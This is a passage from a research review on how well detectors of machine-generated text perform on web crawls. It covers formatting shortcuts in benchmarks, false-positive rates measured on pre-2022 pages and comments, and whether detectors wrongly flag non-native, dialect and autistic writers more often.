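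The threshold τ matters when studying what a later model learned, because the model trains on all the tokens in a document. If every page in a corpus were 40% machine-written, setting τ to 0.5 would give a prevalence of zero, even though 40% of the training text would come from models.

### Shortcuts in formatting and leftover phrases

A detector can also do well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with how models write. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten collections of English scientific texts. Its simple classifier used 27 superficial features, such as average word length and the frequency of commas and line breaks, and had no information about which words a text contained. It scored between 0.83 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect. It scored highest on two collections of abstracts from the preprint server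 arXiv (0.997 and 0.995), and it scored 0.951 on a third arXiv collection.

Most of the difference between the human and machine abstracts in the three arXiv collections came from line breaks. The people who assembled the human abstracts kept the original line wrapping, at about 76 characters, while the models' abstracts were unbroken blocks. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space and only about 2% of the machine ones did, so searching for double spaces was about 99% accurate on one of those collections.

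To test whether existing detectors relied on such clues, Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped the machine-written abstracts in the human style without changing a word. As a control, they re-wrapped the same abstracts in the machine style. For one public detector, trained on ChatGPT answers, the human-style wrapping reversed 42–58% of correct decisions on the arXiv abstracts, over and above the control. It lowered the average machine score by 0.20 to 0.27. (The paper's own abstract says 20–27% of decisions were reversed, which does not match its detailed results.) The average score of another detector, RADAR, barely changed.

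Putting human texts into the machine format reversed at most 2% of correct decisions, so this clue mostly causes detectors to miss machine text and seldom causes them to flag human text as machine-generated. It could still distort work on crawls, because a page's line breaks depend partly on the program that extracts its text. A detector of this kind might score the same page differently in Common Crawl's ready-made text files and in a corpus like FineWeb, whose makers extracted the text themselves.

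A detector trained on such data can fail on other texts. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained the language model RoBERTa on the arXiv collections, it scored over 0.99 on new texts from the same collection. On four collections without the formatting difference, it scored 0.333, the same as a program that always gives one answer. Removing the formatting before training raised that to 0.652. But the machine texts in those four collections did differ from the human ones in style. In three of the four, a classifier based on word frequencies scored at least 0.99 when trained and tested within the same collection. A high benchmark score therefore does not show whether a detector relied on style or on a shortcut such as formatting.

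Leftover chatbot phrases are another shortcut. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched the popular benchmark DetectRL for them. They found openings such as "Here is", refusals and similar traces in 98.5% of Claude's texts. They then trained a detector on the Claude portion. It classified 99.9% of unaltered human and machine texts correctly, but only 12.1% of 560 human texts to which the researchers had added an opening stock phrase announcing an abstract. A new detector trained on cleaned data classified 97.1% of the altered human texts correctly.

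However, training on uncleaned data did not make the detector worse at recognising machine text in other genres and from other models. The detector trained on Claude's uncleaned scientific abstracts had an AUROC of 0.878 on such text, compared with 0.846 to 0.854 for one trained on cleaned abstracts. It had apparently learned more general habits of style as well as the leftover phrases. Such phrases are good evidence of machine text on the web, but many people delete them before publishing, so a benchmark full of them exaggerates how much machine text a detector would catch there.

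Some benchmarks avoid these problems. Emi and Spero deleted common chatbot openings from their test set and standardised its spaces and quotation marks. Jabarian and Imas used less clean passages. Some of the old novels have no full stops, which raised the human novels' average reading-difficulty grade to 45, compared with about 8 to 10 for the machine versions. In one of the machine passages they print, Claude declines to write a joke. Nobody has tested whether these oddities affected their results.

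### Generators that a detector was not built for

Machine text in a past crawl comes from many models, and a detector sold today may never have been tested on some of them. RAID is the best evidence on this because it reports results separately for each generator. The table shows the percentage of unaltered machine-generated texts that four detectors caught in 2024 at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral | Mistral Chat | MPT | MPT Chat |
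|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 classifier (large version) | 96.3 | 53.7 | 33.8 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 52.6 | 41.6 |
| Binoculars | 68.9 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 91.7 | 45.2 | 70.8 |
| GPTZero | 38.8 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 28.9 | 95.6 | 24.8 | 85.9 |
| OriginalityAI | 99.1 | 98.2 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 95.5 | 58.1 | 76.2 |

The GPT-2 classifier did well only on the model it was built for. The other three did well on ChatGPT but detected much less text from Mistral and MPT, two open base models. Base models continue a given text and lack the further training that teaches chat versions to answer users.

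Methods based on perplexity usually treat predictable wording as a sign of machine text, but MPT's text is less predictable than human text. Measured with a small Llama model, average perplexity is 9.1 for human text, 3.4 for ChatGPT's and 14.0 for MPT's, according to figures from Dugan and colleagues. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) reports the effect on a simple likelihood score, whose AUROC was 0.985 on ChatGPT's text and 0.488, slightly worse than guessing, on MPT's.

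Detection depends as much on the generation settings, which a crawl does not record, as on the model. Users of an open model can penalize it for repeating words, and this lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points. On news articles, Binoculars detected every text that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing the likeliest word, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral wrote with random word choice and the repetition penalty.

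Updating the detector can make it worse on old text. Binoculars originally calculated its scores with two Falcon models from 2023. When Cui and colleagues replaced them with two versions of Gemma 4, the share of machine texts it caught at the 0.1% target fell from 41.3% to 0.7%.

Trained classifiers can generalise better. In 2024, Emi and Spero tested Pangram on seven open models whose output was not in its training data, and it caught at least 99.6% of each model's texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Nearly all seven were chat or instruction-following models, however, so the test provides little evidence about base models. Pangram's later failure on GPT-5.4's abstracts also shows that it can detect some unfamiliar models and still miss others.

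A detector's sensitivity on a crawl depends on which models wrote the pages. At its 2024 rates, GPTZero would detect 92% of the machine text if ChatGPT had written nine-tenths of it and MPT the rest, but only 62% if each had written half. Nobody knows the true mixture, but the higher figure is more realistic for early crawls because ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot in those years.

RAID's age makes it useful for testing detectors on old crawls. It includes output from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, so researchers can no longer generate new text from it. For a 2023 crawl, saved output from that period is better test material than anything a 2026 model could produce. If nobody saved a withdrawn model's output in a labelled collection, no one can now measure how much of its text a detector misses.

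### From benchmark scores to web pages

A high benchmark score shows that a detector can separate two particular collections, given their genres, lengths, generators and formatting. The results in *Frontier models need only one text* imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.97 between the collections. That figure reflects everything in the files, including any line breaks and leftover phrases, so it may overstate how different the writing itself is.

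The error rates are harder to transfer to a crawl, because the human half of a benchmark usually consists of tidy documents in a few familiar genres, while a crawl also contains product lists, navigation menus, automatic translations and many very short pages. Researchers can measure false positives on such material directly by using crawls from before 2022 as controls. They have no equivalent method for sensitivity, because nobody has a complete list of the machine-written pages in any crawl. Estimates of how much machine text a detector misses on the web therefore depend on texts that researchers generated themselves.

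## Tests on text written before language models

Researchers can measure a detector's false-positive rate without a benchmark by running it on text published before language models were in use. Its date shows that people wrote it, so every flag is an error, and there is enough old text to measure rates as low as 1 in 10,000. The date has to be reliable. The date printed on a web page can be wrong, but a page that Common Crawl stored in 2020 must have existed by then.

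*Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that detectors' false-positive rates ranged from less than 1% to nearly 100% on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022. One method, based on how highly a language model ranks each word, flagged every document.

### Comments from before GPT-2

Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (*A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, 2026) ran detectors on old comments from Reddit and from the YouTube channels of three American news networks. They reasoned that comments posted by 1 January 2019, before GPT-2 became publicly available, were almost certainly written by humans. Their tables label these comments "2019", so some may be slightly later, but too few people used GPT-2 that year to affect the results much. They kept only comments of more than 50 tokens because the detectors did even worse on shorter ones.

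Dutta and colleagues used two of the detectors, Binoculars and RADAR, as released. RADAR is a classifier trained against a program that paraphrases machine text to escape detection. The researchers trained two others, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, and adjusted both to a false-positive rate of 1% on test data from the same collections as the training data. RAIDAR has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much changes, since models tend to change machine text less than human text. Ghostbuster uses the probabilities that several older and weaker language models give to the words. The table shows the percentage of old comments that each detector flagged. The YouTube columns give the range across the three networks.

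| Detector | r/Democrats | r/Republican | r/BlackPeopleTwitter | YouTube, all comments | YouTube, comments about LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5 | 40.0 | 72.9 | 66–69 | 69–70 |
| Binoculars | 15.2 | 14.6 | 21.4 | not reported | 24–25 |
| RAIDAR | 17.9 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 14–17 | 19–21 |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3 | 18.1 | 12.5 | 17–21 | 27–30 |

RAIDAR and Ghostbuster exceeded their 1% target many times over in every column. The adjustment had worked only for texts like those in the test data.

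Dutta and colleagues also ran the detectors on comments from 2024. RADAR flagged 72.2% of those on r/Democrats, which would suggest widespread machine text if it had not also flagged 62.5% of the old ones. Binoculars flagged a smaller share of r/Republican comments in 2024 (10.0%) than in the old sample. The detectors' error rates are too high and too variable to show whether machine text on these forums increased.

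Dutta and colleagues conclude that detectors flag liberal discussion slightly more often than conservative discussion, but their evidence is mixed. RADAR and RAIDAR flagged clearly more comments on r/Democrats than on r/Republican, Binoculars flagged almost equal shares, and Ghostbuster flagged more on r/Republican. On YouTube, each detector's rates for the liberal network MSNBC and the conservative Fox News were within four percentage points of each other. The samples also seem to have been small. The margins of error on the Reddit figures, mostly three or four points, are consistent with samples of 500 to 600 comments, although the researchers had collected at least 16,000 old comments from each forum.

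They also warn that detectors may silence Black and LGBTQ+ people. Of the Reddit comments, RADAR and Binoculars flagged the most on r/BlackPeopleTwitter, but RAIDAR and Ghostbuster flagged the fewest there, and nobody knows how many of the commenters were Black. The results for comments on LGBTQ+ topics are more consistent. All three detectors with a comparison figure flagged them more often than YouTube comments in general, and Ghostbuster's rate was 8 to 11 points higher. But the researchers selected these comments by subject, so the difference may come from the topic or its vocabulary rather than from who wrote them.

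They then tried to improve RAIDAR by adding the old comments it had flagged most confidently to its training data as human text, retraining it, and repeating the process. Its false-positive rate on YouTube comments fell only from 14–17% to 9–15%. The company Pangram, which retrained its own classifier on false positives in much the same way, reports a false-positive rate close to zero. RAIDAR probably benefited less because it learns only from measures of how much a rewrite changed the text, while Pangram's neural network learns from the text itself.

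### Web pages from 2019 to 2021

Visokay and colleagues ran this kind of test on Common Crawl. They set the open Pangram model and Binoculars to a false-positive rate of 1% on human text from a benchmark. They then ran both detectors on 1.77 million English-language pages from the 30 crawls of 2019 to 2021, which they used as controls. The table shows the percentage of these pages that each detector flagged.

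| Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| English-only, 900–1,800 characters | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| English-only, .com domains | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| English-only, .edu domains | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| English-only, most central sites | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| Bilingual pages | 28.5 | 2.8 |

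The benchmark again gave too low a figure, especially for the open Pangram model on bilingual pages, where Common Crawl had detected English and at least one other language. These pages were about a quarter of the total but produced about two-thirds of the model's errors. Binoculars, another detector, flagged only 2.8% of them. The Pangram model may have made more errors on these pages because Visokay and colleagues scored them all with the English settings. Common Crawl's language label can reflect a menu or footer, so the main text of some pages may have been in another language.

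The open model's errors also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pangram 3.3*, the model card for one of the company's commercial detectors, that lists, tables of contents and "templated or automated writing" are more likely than other text to cause false positives. A detector that reacts to the layout of a shop's product pages may flag thousands of pages from that shop.

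The 4.5% also depends on the sample. Visokay and colleagues deliberately included many pages from the web's most central sites, which are the large platforms and institutions that other important sites link to. The open model made the most errors on those pages. Weighting each tier of sites by its share of all pages would lower the rate to roughly 3%. Pew Research Center used the same model with its own cut-off on a simple random sample of English pages, and the model flagged only about 1% of pages in crawls from before ChatGPT.

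Visokay and colleagues could not afford to run the commercial Pangram 4 on every page, so they drew 670 pages at random from each control crawl and submitted up to 750 words per page. It flagged 2 of the 20,100 pages, even counting verdicts of mixed authorship. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, the company's own tests found a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000. At that rate, the expected number of flags in a sample of this size is about one, so two are compatible with the company's figure. Pangram provided research credits for the study but, according to Visokay and colleagues, did not direct their decisions or review the work before its release.

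Two other studies found similarly low false-positive rates for commercial detectors on ordinary prose. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram 3.3.2 on 5,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, counting only high-confidence verdicts of "AI written". It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, the last of which closed the day after ChatGPT's release. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants.

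A trained classifier might do well on old text because it was trained on that text. Pangram Labs built its first classifier with human documents from 2021 or earlier, and outsiders do not know which web pages it has used since. The organiser of an online romance-book community tested this possibility in *Scanning for Pangram errors* by buying 45 old books that seemed to have no digital edition, scanning them and submitting all 2.9 million words to Pangram. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and flagged four as machine-generated. All four contained tables invented by the program that converted the scans into text. Pangram had therefore made no errors on the books' own words, which suggests that its false-positive rate on such prose is below about 0.04%. It cannot have memorised these books, but it may have learned from many similar ones. Books are also a poor test of whether it has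 learned the layouts of common websites from pages like those in the control crawls.

### Why the results are compatible

A false-positive rate applies to one detector, at one cut-off, on one kind of text. Dutta and colleagues tested research detectors on short, informal comments, whereas the Pangram 4 test used a commercial detector on pages with at least 500 characters of text (about 80 words). Dutta and colleagues' answer to whether such systems are ready for real-world use is "a resounding no". That is fair for the detectors they tested, which did not include any version of Pangram.

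Both studies tested Binoculars, which flagged 15–21% of old Reddit comments but only 3.0% of old English-only web pages. Text length probably explains part of the difference, because Binoculars flagged 6.9% of the shortest web pages but 1.3% of the longest, and many of the Reddit comments must have been shorter than any of the pages. The studies also used different cut-offs, which may explain some of the difference.

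The studies agree that a false positive rate set on a benchmark may not hold on other text. RAIDAR, Ghostbuster and the open Pangram model were each adjusted to a 1% rate on text resembling their own training data, but their rates were much higher on old text from the web. A researcher who plans to use a detector on a crawl should therefore measure its errors on older pages of the same kind rather than rely on its documented rate.

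### Whether false positives make flagging hopeless

A common objection to flagging single documents is that wrong flags will outnumber right ones where machine text is rare. By Bayes' rule, with false-positive rate f and sensitivity s, the two are equally common when the prevalence is

$$\pi^{*}=\frac{f}{s+f}$$

Below that prevalence, most flags are wrong. The table again assumes a sensitivity of 0.725 for both detectors.

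| Detector and pages | False-positive rate | Prevalence at which half of the flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open Pangram, bilingual | 28.5% | 28% |
| Open Pangram, English-only | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Pangram 4, all pages | 0.01% | 0.014%, or about 1 page in 7,000 |

The objection is correct for the open model on bilingual pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20% of bilingual pages contained generated or edited text in August 2026. If the model's sensitivity on those pages is also 0.725, about three in five of its flags would be wrong. The objection is also correct for English-only pages in early crawls, when prevalence was low. But it does not hold for Pangram 4 on typical pages. Even if its true false-positive rate were 0.036%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, most of its flags would be right at any prevalence above about 1 page in 2,000.

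A detector's error rate on an unusual kind of page can be much higher than its average error rate. Suppose that one page in 1,000 uses a certain template. A sample of 20,100 would contain about 20 such pages, and Pangram 4 could wrongly flag a tenth of them without exceeding the two errors that Visokay and colleagues observed. If a flagged page comes from a site that existed before 2022, a researcher can check for this problem by running the detector on the site's pre-2022 pages. If it flags many of them, that suggests it is reacting to the site's usual style or layout.

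### Missed text and early machine text

Tests on old text don't measure sensitivity, since a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. When Nakajima and Mizuno gave Pangram 3.3.2 old abstracts that models had rewritten, it classified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human.

Binoculars may have a worse version of the same problem. It caught 73% of the machine text from the RAID benchmark, but the statistical model that Visokay and colleagues fitted to their data implies that it flags machine-written web pages only about as often as human-written ones. If that estimate is right, Binoculars has a low false-positive rate on web pages mainly because it rarely flags any page.

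The design also assumes that old text contains almost no output from language models. This is a safe assumption for text from before 2019. Dutta and colleagues cite research showing that automated accounts at that time mostly shared or repeated what people had written. The assumption is less certain for 2019 to 2021, because some people published text from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Counting correct detections of such text as errors makes a detector look worse than it is.

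Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4 to check how often this happened. It flagged none of the 1,593 pages that the open model had flagged in the smaller sample. If many of those pages had been early machine text, Pangram 4 should have flagged a good number of them too. The check is not completely independent, because both detectors come from Pangram Labs. If the old documents that the company labelled as human included some GPT-2 text, its classifiers may have learned to classify such text as human. But that would require a lot of unnoticed machine text, and the clustering by site already offers a simpler explanation for the open model's flags.

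### Changes in human writing since 2022

A detector's error rate on pages from 2020 applies to human-written pages from 2025 only if people still write in much the same way. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may pick up its vocabulary. The detector could then wrongly flag more human-written pages, and tests on old text would not reveal the increase.

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Several words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "intricate", became much more common after its release. Researchers published lists of such words in March and April 2024, and the use of "delve" and "intricate" declined from April. ChatGPT also favours some more common words, such as "significant" and "additionally", and their use continued to rise. The use of "is"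 and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, continued to fall.

Leiter and colleagues suggested that a new model, GPT-4o, caused the drop in "delve". Geng and Trotta reply that GPT-4o came out only in May 2024, after the decline had begun. They think that scientists kept using chatbots but learned to remove the words that had become notorious, or to choose answers without them. This takes very little effort. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four of these words, the words became less frequent in the results but did not disappear.

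These counts cannot establish that people now write like chatbots, though they are often taken as a sign of it. An abstract that a model polished and an abstract by someone who has absorbed a model's habits both add to the count for "significant". Geng and Trotta attribute the continuing changes mainly to the use of models, but they think it likely that users' own language is changing too.

They also ran Binoculars on the first 1,000 abstracts of each year from 2018 to 2025, and the average score did not change over time. This is weak evidence that human writing stayed the same, because the scores also changed very little when GPT-4o-mini revised the abstracts. The detector would probably have missed a gradual shift in human style too.

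Measuring a detector's false-positive rate on current human writing requires recent text that people certainly wrote without a model. Dycke and colleagues collected 95 such texts with their logging editor for the AITDNA dataset, but that is far too few to check a rate of 0.01%. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. Without better data, Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rates in their prevalence model change once after 2021. They assume a change from 4.5% to about 3% or 7% would be fairly ordinary, but they have no recent pages known to be human-written, so they can't check whether it happened.

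The uncertainty affects only human pages written since about 2023. Many pages in later crawls have not changed since before 2022, and the rates from the control crawls should still hold for them.

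## Which human writers are wrongly flagged

A false-positive rate is an average over many writers. A detector that flags 1% of human pages might make its mistakes at random, or it might rarely flag most writers and regularly flag one small group. Most research on these errors uses student writing, because a wrong flag can lead to an accusation of cheating. If a developer used the detector to remove machine-generated pages from a crawl, the same errors would determine whose pages were wrongly deleted.

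### The 2023 study of non-native English

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reprints the study that started the debate, which Liang and four colleagues first published in 2023. In March of that year, they ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education forum and were written in 2020 or earlier. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

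Liang and colleagues suspected that low perplexity was the cause. A writer with a small vocabulary tends to choose common words in common combinations, which a language model can easily predict. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choice in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged fell to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

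These two experiments show that the detectors reacted strongly to vocabulary, but do not measure false positives, because ChatGPT had revised every essay. A flag on one of the simplified American essays was arguably correct, and the 11.8% is better understood as a low detection rate for AI-edited text. Oddly, the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT had revised them.

The study acknowledges that its samples were small, but chance cannot explain a gap of 56 percentage points when the margin of error on either figure is about ten points or less. A more serious problem is that the two groups differed in age, country and writing task as well as in native language. Text length may also matter. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that the detection company Turnitin later found a gap between native and non-native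 writers only in texts of under 300 words, below its recommended minimum. Most of the seven detectors were built on GPT-2, and companies have since released newer detectors.

### Later tests of non-native writing

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech. They took 450 essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years and 450 by native schoolchildren, and measured the log perplexity of each with a small Llama model. The learners' essays averaged 3.48 and the children's 3.19, so the learners' writing was less predictable, the opposite of the English result. The choice of model does not explain the reversal, because the same procedure reproduced the English result, with averages of 2.50 for Liang's TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones.

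Their explanation is that learners' limited vocabulary lowers perplexity by making a text more predictable, while their spelling and grammar mistakes raise it. In Czech, the mistakes have the larger effect because the complicated word endings give learners many chances to make them. Essays by 29 proficient learners averaged only 2.97. A detector that relied on perplexity might therefore be more likely to wrongly flag learners who write correct but plain sentences than beginners.

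Al Ali and colleagues also built two Czech detectors, and neither consistently flagged learners more often than native speakers. The first version of one, a fine-tuned language model, seemed to, flagging 47.6% of the learners' essays and 28.4% of the native children's. But the native essays contained non-breaking spaces, a special character that the detector had apparently learned to treat as a sign of human writing. With ordinary spaces instead, it flagged 57.6% of the native essays, so the apparent bias against learners came from a difference in file format. Both detectors had such high error rates that we can't infer much from them about good detectors.

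Their test of a commercial detector, Plagramme, is more useful. The table compares Plagramme's false-positive rates with the average rates for the seven detectors from 2023.

| Detector | Essays | Non-native | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors in 2023, average | English: TOEFL and American eighth grade | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Plagramme | The same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme | Czech: learners and schoolchildren | 2% | 1% |
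| Plagramme | Czech: proficient learners and native 16- to 18-year-olds | 0% | 3.5% |

Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23%), while the best of the seven earlier detectors flagged 48%. It flagged none of the American essays, so at least one recent commercial detector still flags non-native writers more often on the original essays. Perplexity does not seem to explain the remaining gap, because Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with how predictable the essays were. Plagramme showed no clear gap on the Czech essays, but those samples contained at most 100 essays each, and the true rate at which it flags learners' essays could be as high as 7%.

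Isley and colleagues tested two other commercial detectors on a larger sample, admissions essays that applicants wrote before ChatGPT. GPTZero 3.9 flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the applicants, and Pangram 3.1 did so for 0.3%. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. They could have missed a modest gap, because at a rate of 0.8% even a pool of 4,000 applicants would include only about 32 who were wrongly flagged. Applicants to a competitive American master's program also probably write better English than many people who publish English web pages.

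Their low rates apply only to the strictest verdicts. When Isley and colleagues also counted GPTZero's "mixed" and less confident verdicts, its error rate per essay rose about tenfold. A researcher looking for AI-edited as well as fully generated text would need those looser categories. The paper does not report whether the additional errors fell equally on native and non-native writers.

### The effect of professional editing

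Comparisons between groups of people can always reflect differences in subject or task. *Style as a Confound* avoids this by comparing two versions of the same document. Its 135,389 pairs come from an editing company, where native speakers corrected manuscripts by non-native writers. If non-native English itself caused the flags, editing should reduce them. The table shows how five of the 13 open detectors responded to documents from 2018 to 2022.

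| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |

Editing lowered the writers' risk of a false flag from MAGE, a trained classifier, but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which use language-model probabilities. Heavier editing tended to have larger effects. MAGE's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. More native-sounding English therefore does not protect writers from false flags by every detector.

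The study has no native writers for comparison and tested no commercial detectors, so it cannot show whether today's products treat the two groups differently. It also converted every detector's output to a common scale and used the same cut-off of 0.5. Some of the very high rates may therefore reflect a badly placed cut-off, although that would not explain why the same edits moved scores in opposite directions.

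For text written since 2022, a gap in flag rates between groups is no longer good evidence of bias. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. It had shown no such gap on the older essays, so the most likely explanation is that international applicants used AI more. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in letters to a dermatology journal. Detectors were more likely to flag letters by authors from three Asian countries in 2024 than in 2020. When the researchers had AI polish letters for readability, detectors flagged 75–85% of them regardless of the authors' language background.

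### Dialect, age and autism

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) studied a wider range of writers in *BAID*. They collected human texts from 41 groups, had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite each one in a similar style, and ran four open detectors, but no commercial ones, on about 208,000 pairs. The table gives results for Desklib, a trained classifier and the most consistent of the four.

| Texts | Human texts flagged | Machine versions flagged |
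|---|---|---|
| Student essays by English learners | 23% | 99% |
| Student essays by other students | 15% | 99% |
| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% | 49% |
| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% | 62% |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 74% | 67% |
| African American Vernacular English | 80% | 66% |
| Standard American English | 65% | 88% |

The student essays come from American standardised writing assessments, so the comparison between learners and other students is fairer than the one from 2023. The gap is eight percentage points, compared with 56 in 2023. Desklib's rates for Black, white and Hispanic students were all between 13% and 15%.

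The detectors did much worse on dialects. On Singlish and African American English, Desklib flagged human texts more often than machine imitations of them, so a flag was weak evidence that a person had written the text. Another detector, E5-small, flagged 65% of the human Singlish texts and only 9% of the imitations. But Desklib also flagged 65% of the Standard American English texts, so dialect cannot be the only cause. Many of the texts in this part of the benchmark are text messages or social media posts, and detectors do badly on short, informal writing in general. The dialect samples also come from different sources (the Singlish ones from a collection of text messages), so the effect of dialect is hard to separate from that of the medium.

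Age had a different effect. Desklib flagged more of the older bloggers' posts than the teenagers', but it also flagged more of the machine versions of those posts. It apparently gave higher scores to that kind of writing whether a person or a machine produced it, so a single cut-off was stricter for older bloggers than for teenagers.

Chambers and Kelley tested the claim, previously based on personal accounts, that detectors often mistake autistic people's writing for machine text. They ran one detector, OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 classifier, on about 60,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums about autism and 12 general forums. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, which might have explained the difference, so they repeated the test with the first 300 words of longer posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, still a statistically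 significant difference.

Perplexity does not explain this gap either, since it was about the same in both groups. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, and some posts postdate ChatGPT. The difference is also tiny compared with the effect of genre. The GPT-2 classifier flagged fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts but 93% of the manuscripts in *Style as a Confound*. The two studies may have set up the classifier differently, but on a web crawl it would probably wrongly flag a far larger share of academic writing than of writing by autistic people.

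None of this shows how current commercial detectors treat dialect or autistic writers.

### One cut-off for many kinds of writer

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that such gaps are partly unavoidable. Human writing comes from many populations, and someone judging a single anonymous text does not know which of them the writer belongs to. Let Hₖ be the distribution of texts by group k, M the distribution of machine texts, and s the detector's sensitivity. Applying the total-variation bound to each group separately gives

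$$\text{false-positive rate in group }k\;\ge\; s-\mathrm{TV}(H_k,M)$$

If one group's writing is close to machine text, a detector that catches most machine text must also flag many people in that group. Garland imagines a university where 10% of students write at a distance of 0.05 from machine text. A detector that catches 80% of machine text must flag at least 75% of those students' texts, which is 7.5% of all honest submissions. If the university capped every student's false-positive rate at 1%, the detector could catch at most 6% of machine text.

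A less extreme example shows how the choice of cut-off shifts errors between groups. Suppose that writers in group A produce 90% of human pages and writers in group B produce the other 10%. A detector's scores for group A, group B and machine text each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for group A, 2 for group B and 4 for machine text.

| Cut-off set to flag | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Machine text caught |
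|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of group A | 1% | 37% | 95% |
| 1% of all human pages | 0.05% | 9.6% | 76% |
| 1% of group B | under 0.001% | 1% | 37% |

The middle row shows what a developer would get by calibrating on a random sample of old pages. The overall false-positive rate is 1%, as intended, but about 96% of the false positives are pages from group B. Giving group B the same protection reduces sensitivity by more than half. If these scores captured everything useful in the wording, the distance between group B and machine text would be 0.68, and any detector with a sensitivity of 95% would flag at least 27% of group B's pages.

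Garland's conclusion that better engineering cannot remove the problem holds only where the texts themselves overlap. Two groups of texts can overlap on one detector's score and still differ in ways that a better detector would pick up, as the fall from 61% to 23% on the same TOEFL essays suggests. Nobody has shown that any real group's writing is as close to machine text as Garland's example assumes, and Garland acknowledges that a classifier's errors cannot prove that it is.

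Garland's practical advice, which does not depend on those unknown distances, is to run a detector on confirmed human writing from each group and for each kind of task, and to set separate cut-offs where the false-positive rates differ. A university can do this because it knows its students. A crawl records very little about who wrote a page, so a developer could set separate cut-offs by language, length or domain, but not by the writer's first language or dialect.

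### What a developer loses by deleting flagged pages

Suppose a developer applies the most sensitive cut-off in the example to a million human pages. The filter would delete 9,000 of the 900,000 pages by group A and about 37,000 of the 100,000 by group B. Group B's share of the human text would fall from 10% to 6.6%, and a model trained on the remaining pages would have fewer examples of how those people write and what they write about. The open Pangram model already has a similar imbalance, wrongly flagging bilingual pages about six times as often as English-only ones.

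A detector that almost never flags human text does much less damage. A group's false-positive rate cannot exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share of human pages, which is the rate the group would face if every error fell on it. For Pangram 4, the confidence interval from the old crawls that Visokay and colleagues tested has an upper end of 0.036%. Even if that were the true overall rate, a group that wrote a tenth of the pages would face a rate of at most 0.36%, though the limit for a group that wrote one page in a thousand would be 36%.

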